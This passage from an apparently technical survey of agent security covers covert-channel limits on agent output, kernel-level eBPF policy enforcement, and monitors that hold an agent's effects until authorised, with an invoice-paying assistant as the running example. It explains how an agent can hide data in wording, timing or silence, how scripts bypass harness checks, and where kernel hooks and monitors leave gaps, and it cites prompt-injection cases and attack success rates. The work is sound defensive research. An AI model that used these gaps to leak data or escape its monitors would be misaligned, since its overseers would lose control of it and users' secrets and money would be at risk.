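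*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) distinguishes signals in the content of messages from signals in their timing, size, number or order. An agent that can word the same confirmation in several ways can convey hidden information by its choice of wording. A content filter doesn't block the message, because each version is harmless on its own.

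An agent can leak a secret through the timing of its messages. This leak is harder to describe as an effect than a file write, because what a delay reveals depends on how long it would have been with a different secret. A rule against the leak is therefore a hyperproperty, a property of a set of runs. A monitor that observes only one run can enforce it only through a stricter rule, such as sending every message at a fixed time.

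*AgenticOS* (2026), an operating system design for agents, uses several rules of this type. It sends requests only in fixed time windows, pads outputs to standard sizes, limits the number of messages and, for sensitive work, restricts messages to fixed templates. According to the paper, these measures reduce covert channels but cannot eliminate them.

Metere explains why some capacity remains. An agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent. The realistic aim is therefore a limit on capacity. Suppose the invoice assistant's harness sends messages only at set times and only from a list of templates with no free text. With four templates and one opportunity an hour, there are five possible outcomes each hour, including silence:

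```
4 templates, once an hour:   log₂(4 + 1) ≈ 2.3 bits an hour
1 template, once a day:      log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit a day
```

A 16-digit number contains about 53 bits. The first arrangement could leak the whole number in about 23 hours, while the second would take 53 days. Whether either limit is acceptable depends on how long the number must stay secret. An outsider who can also see refusals gains another signal, so ARM tracks refusals.

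Metere's monitor lets agents write more freely. It rewrites each message in a standard form to remove variation that carries no meaning, and it keeps a budget of suspicious bits for each destination. It can also add random delays to reduce a timing channel, but closing the channel requires a fixed schedule, which delays every message.

To test the monitor, Metere built 15 programs that hide data in text, images or sound and measured how much of the data a receiver could still recover. The receiver recovered nothing from any channel that the monitor could destroy. The exception was an image's average brightness, which the monitor could not remove without ruining the image, so it enforces a limit there instead.

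These measurements cover only the 15 programs, not every possible way to hide data. A proof needs an upper bound that holds for every possible way, which is easier to obtain for a short list of templates than for free text. The templates also limit what the assistant can legitimately report. If a supplier asks why a payment is late and no template fits, a person has to write the reply.

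## Moving the check into the operating system

A shell command can avoid the checks in a harness's file and web tools, but like every other program on the machine, it has to make system calls to the operating system's kernel to open a file or contact a server. A check in the kernel therefore covers child processes and new scripts without anyone listing them. The drawback is that the kernel handles files, processes and connections, while the invoice assistant's policy is about suppliers and account numbers.

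### System calls, hooks and eBPF

On Linux, the system call `openat` opens a file, `connect` opens a network connection, `write` sends data to either, and `execve` starts another program. A Python script and a compiled tool make the same calls. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its framework on the system call interface because agents need it for files, networking and processes, and because it is now very stable, while agent harnesses change much faster.

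The kernel's Linux Security Modules hooks can refuse an operation before it happens. Tracepoints, another kind of hook, mainly serve to observe events.

eBPF lets an administrator attach small programs to these hooks without rebuilding the kernel. As Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, explain, the kernel first verifies that such a program terminates and uses memory safely. This protects the kernel from the program, but it doesn't show that the program enforces the right policy or that the hooks cover every route to a resource. Georget and colleagues found three Linux system calls with no hook at all, so interception still needs evidence.

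### How ActPlane expresses policies

ActPlane is a policy engine that runs in the Linux kernel through eBPF. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, first studied the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave in 64 popular software projects. They found 1,361 policies:

| What the policy concerns | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or style of communication | 17% | Explain a change before making it |
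| Contents of files | 38% | Prefer one kind of variable declaration |
| A single operation | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| Several operations, by order or data flow | 16% | Test before committing |

ActPlane targets the last two groups, which make up 45% of the policies. Most policies leave out details that a rule needs, such as which command runs the tests, so a language model reads the project and writes the rules. GPT-5.5 wrote rules that compiled for all 607 policies in these two groups, though a rule that compiles may still be wrong.

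A rule names a source, an operation, an effect and a reason, and may add a condition on earlier events. Two rules for the invoice assistant might look like this:

```
source AGENT = exec "assistant"

rule protect-payees:
  block write "/data/payees.csv" if AGENT
  because "Only the user may change the address book."

rule backup-first:
  block exec "pay" if AGENT
    unless after exec "backup" exits 0 since write "/data/ledger.csv"
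  because "Back up the ledger, then pay."
```

The second rule lets the program `pay` start only if a backup has succeeded since the last change to the ledger. Because the rule names a program, a different payment program would avoid it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with rules about `git`, although a custom Git client's file writes and connections still reach the hooks. Rules about files and servers are therefore safer than rules about commands.

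`block` refuses an operation before it happens, which complete mediation requires. `kill` ends the process afterwards, and `notify` only sends the agent a message. In the translated rules, however, 66% of the clauses use `notify`, 29% use `block` and 5% use `kill`, so the kernel would remind the agent of the rule without enforcing it for most of the policies that ActPlane can cover.

### Labels on processes and files

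ActPlane keeps a set of labels for each process, file and network endpoint. A process that reads a labelled file takes on the file's labels, and any file it writes takes on the process's labels. Child processes inherit labels from their parents. If a script copies part of a saved email into `notes.txt`, any program that later reads `notes.txt` also carries the email's label, and a rule can stop that program from contacting an outside server. Nobody has to declare what either program reads or writes.

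These labels apply to whole processes rather than to individual values. If one harness process reads both an email and the address book, everything it writes afterwards carries both labels. The kernel cannot determine which of the two an account number came from, so it must either allow both the genuine payment and the forged one or block both. FIDES can distinguish the two payments because it labels each argument.

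Labels also accumulate in long sessions, a problem known as label creep. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess without the old labels. This is safe only if the old process cannot pass tainted data to the new one, for example in its command-line arguments.

Rules loaded before the agent starts apply to the agent and all its descendants. The agent can add restrictions for itself or a sub-agent, and a checker in the kernel rejects any addition that would weaken an inherited rule. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore remove only the restrictions the agent set for itself.

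The enforcement engine has about 1,800 lines of code, which is small enough to inspect, but it depends on the much larger Linux kernel. Zheng and colleagues place the rule compiler outside the trusted base. That seems too generous, because a compiler bug could weaken the rules loaded before the agent starts.

### Explaining refusals to the agent

An ordinary sandbox returns an error such as "operation not permitted", so the agent doesn't learn what to do differently. ActPlane gives the agent the reason written in the rule. To measure the benefit, Zheng and colleagues replayed 190 sequences of actions, 114 of which broke a rule, and let an agent continue for up to five more steps. They counted a violation as resolved if the system detected it and the agent then complied.

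| | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant sequences handled correctly, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that filters tool calls | 44 | 48 |
| Fixed patterns for tool calls | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without reasons | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 |

ActPlane detected about three quarters of the violations whether or not it gave the agent reasons. The agent complied after 97.7% of detections when it received reasons and 31.4% when it didn't. ActPlane's advantage over the other systems was largest when a script or an innocent-looking file hid the forbidden action.

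Detection matters more for mediation than the agent's response does, and ActPlane missed 23% of the violations. Many of the model's rules were too narrow. After the model revised them using evidence from the misses, detection rose to 94.7%, but this was measured on the same sequences, not new ones.

A second test used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks from the benchmark OpenAgentSafety. A model wrote a policy from each task's description before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely on 106 tasks. ActPlane prevented the unsafe behaviour on 78 of them, or 74%, but it also intervened on 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it. The 28 failures involved harmful chat messages, unsafe file contents, and effects inside other services, such as a change to a database. The policy contained a suitable rule for the effects inside other services, but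 the agent caused them through a path that the hooks did not cover.

The checks add little time. With 32 rules, ActPlane added 1.9% to a replay of an agent's tool calls and 6.5% to a build of the Linux kernel, which creates many processes and files. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired in these measurements, so they exclude the time needed to handle a refusal.

### From a formal model to system calls

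ActPlane's rules name operations directly, whereas ClawLess starts from a more abstract model and translates it. The model contains entities, such as files, processes and sockets (the endpoints of network connections), and three scopes: the monitor, the agent, and a sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads or writes. Each scope has a set of permissions for each entity. `Read` and `Write` have their usual meanings, `Append` allows only additions, and `NoExecute` forbids running the entity in that scope. `Visible` lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it.

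Permissions can depend on the past. An agent that may read a secret file and write to a socket can leak the file, but a permanent ban on either would prevent useful work. ClawLess can instead withdraw network access once the agent has read the file:

```
if the agent reads secret file f at time t:
    from then on, Write is not in the agent's permissions for any outside socket
```

An automated solver tests whether a configuration satisfies such policies. It would report, for instance, a downloaded script that the agent may run outside the sandbox. A compiler then turns the permissions into rules for system calls, using a table that includes these entries:

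| | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|
| File | `read`, `mmap`, `sendfile` | `write`, `mmap`, `sendfile` |
| Socket | `recvfrom`, `recvmsg` | `sendto`, `sendmsg` |

`sendfile` copies data straight from a file to a socket, so it needs `Read` for the file and `Write` for the socket. `mmap` maps a file into the program's memory. The program can then read the file without further system calls, so the check has to happen when the program maps it.

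The solver verifies only the policy, not the table or the code that enforces the policy. If the table left out a system call that can send data, a verified policy would still let data leak through that call. Lu and colleagues don't prove that the table is complete, and they report no experiments. They run the agent on gVisor, a substitute kernel that shields the real one by handling most system calls in an ordinary process. They assume that gVisor and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, though they concede that no software or hardware is free of them.

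### What a system call does not reveal

When the invoice assistant pays Acme, the kernel receives a `connect` to the bank's server and a `write` of encrypted bytes. A payment to a fraudster produces the same two calls. Even without encryption, a kernel program would have to parse the bank's messages to find the account number.

Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) makes this limit part of a specification for systems that check agents' actions. Of its four designs, kernel monitoring is the hardest to bypass, but it handles calls such as `connect()` and `write()` rather than actions such as "send email". It can enforce fixed prohibitions, for example on a file or a network address, but it cannot decide whether an action fits the user's request. A product that relies on it alone therefore does not conform to the specification. Errico recommends it as a backstop behind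 a check that has access to the tool call.

The specification also states that the kernel has no access to the session's context. ActPlane shows that this claim is too strong, because its labels record which files a process has read and can stop the process from sending data afterwards. But the labels do not record what the user asked for or what a message means.

AgentSight is designed to connect the two levels. It intercepts the agent's decrypted exchanges with the model and records kernel events, then matches them by process ancestry, timing and shared text such as filenames. In one test, it traced the theft of a password file back to a web page with hidden instructions. But AgentSight only observes, and its matches are inferences. An action that shortly follows a model's reply may have a different cause.

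### Turning a tool call into an allowlist

AgentKernel, a proposed operating system layer for agents, makes the connection before the tool runs. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, divide the check into two phases:

1. Outside the kernel, fixed rules compare the tool call with the permissions of the agent and the tool. In unclear cases, a language model also judges whether the call fits the user's goal. The result is an allowlist of files and network addresses for this call.
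2. A privileged program installs the allowlist in eBPF probes before the tool starts. The tool's child processes inherit the same limits.

If the developer, the operator and the current context each set permissions, the tool receives only those that all three allow. A converter that needs one input file and one output file might get access to just those two. If it tried to upload the input, the kernel would block the connection, regardless of the tool's description.

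A proof of containment then needs two steps:

```
actual effects ⊆ effects possible under the allowlist ⊆ verified request
```

The kernel enforces the first step. The second step depends on how precisely an allowlist can express the request. Listing the two files may be precise enough for the converter. But the allowlist for `send_money` has to include the bank's server, and access to that server permits a payment to any account, so the second step fails even if the kernel enforces the allowlist perfectly.

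The tool must also run as a separate process, because if `send_money` is a Python function inside the harness, the kernel has no process boundary at which to apply a different allowlist. A proof also requires the kernel to refuse a forbidden call before it takes effect, whereas Zou and colleagues describe pausing a process when it violates its limits.

AgentKernel is still mainly a design. Zou and colleagues have neither proved its properties mechanically nor measured its speed or security. Their argument assumes that the agent can reach models, tools and storage only through AgentKernel, and they leave whoever deploys it to ensure this.

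### Holding an effect until someone authorizes it

Sometimes only later events show whether an action is harmful. *Kairos* gives the example of an installation guide that tells a coding agent to add a Git hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits code. Many projects use such hooks, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. Kairos lets the agent continue with a private copy of the change. When the agent commits, the script tries to send out a private key. The monitor refuses the request and, with that evidence, discards the hook.

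Kairos does not use eBPF. It runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel and places the monitor outside. Changes to the project folder pass through a process on the host, and network requests pass through a proxy that decrypts them. For each effect, the monitor can release it, refuse it or defer the decision. Whether it can hold a deferred effect depends on what the agent needs next:

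| Effect | What the agent receives meanwhile | Can the monitor hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a project file | A private copy with the change | Yes |
| Request that only reports success | A substitute reply | Yes |
| Request whose real answer the agent needs | Nothing | No, it must decide before sending |
| Request already sent | The real answer | No, and it cannot undo the effect |

The prototype treats web requests that change something as holdable, and page fetches as needing an immediate decision. Whether a payment can be held depends on what the assistant needs next. A substitute reply is enough for a while if the assistant needs only to know that the bank accepted the payment, but the monitor has to decide before sending the payment if the next step needs the bank's real confirmation number.

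Effects that follow a held effect may depend on it, so the monitor holds them together and later applies or discards them as a group. The monitor cannot erase the substitute reply from the model's conversation, so if it discards the payment, it has to notify the agent that the payment never happened. Otherwise the agent might report the invoice as paid.

*Kairos* guarantees that every effect leaving the virtual machine passes the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nobody outside can observe a refused effect. These guarantees hold even if the agent is fully hostile, provided that the monitor and host work correctly and the monitored channels are the only way out. The connection to the model's provider is an exception, because the monitor logs and releases that traffic, so the guarantees also assume that the provider does not help the attacker.

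Even with these guarantees, the monitor can still release the wrong effects. A fixed policy releases an effect if the values that control it match values from trusted sources and its data is allowed to go to its destination. Operators can also list effects that the monitor must always refuse. Anything else goes to a person or a language model, which an attacker may be able to persuade. On one benchmark, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence and 8.8% with the monitor. The remaining successes were mainly on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document.

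On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of tasks when there was no attack. When the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have deferred, completion fell to 42.7%. These runs used simulated tools, and an adapter gave the monitor each tool's name and arguments. They therefore test the monitor's decisions but not the virtual machine's boundary, where the monitor would have to work from file operations and web requests. Holding effects also lowers completion on longer tasks. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, those that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their completion rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

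### The invoice assistant with both checks

A combined design for the invoice assistant can run the harness, the model's generated code and all other tools in a virtual machine that holds no bank credentials. A small payment service outside the virtual machine holds the credentials and is the only process that may connect to the bank. `send_money` passes this service a supplier's name and an amount. The service looks up the account number in the address book, checks the 2,000-euro limit and sends the payment. The service's decision code could come with proofs like those for *Agenra*.

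The agent submits a name instead of an account number, so the payee rule no longer depends on labels that follow the number through the model. If the user types a new account number, the service must receive it directly from the user, because the harness could alter it.

| Attempt | What stops it |
|---|---|
| A script started by `run_shell` contacts the bank | The network boundary |
| `write_file` or a script changes the address book | The file boundary |
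| A forged invoice supplies "new bank details" | The payment service, which accepts only names |
| The agent requests payments above the limit | The payment service |
| A forged invoice asks for 900 euros in Acme's name | Nothing, because the policy allows the payment |
| The bank adds an unannounced fee | Nothing on the user's computer |

For the designs in the first two rows, interception depends on a few channels and one credential. A proof must still show that the virtual machine has no other channels to the outside and that no other program on the host will pay on the agent's behalf. The service must also handle requests one at a time and avoid paying twice when a reply is lost.

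Neither layer controls what happens on other people's computers. If the assistant is allowed to use a remote MCP server for bookkeeping, the local kernel handles only the connection to it. The server could pay an invoice with its own bank credentials, bypassing the local payment service. An allowed email could also lead to a payment that bypasses the service if a human bookkeeper reads it and makes the transfer. To cover these payments, the bookkeeping server and the bookkeeper would need checks of their own, or the policy would have to treat every message that could trigger a payment as a payment request.
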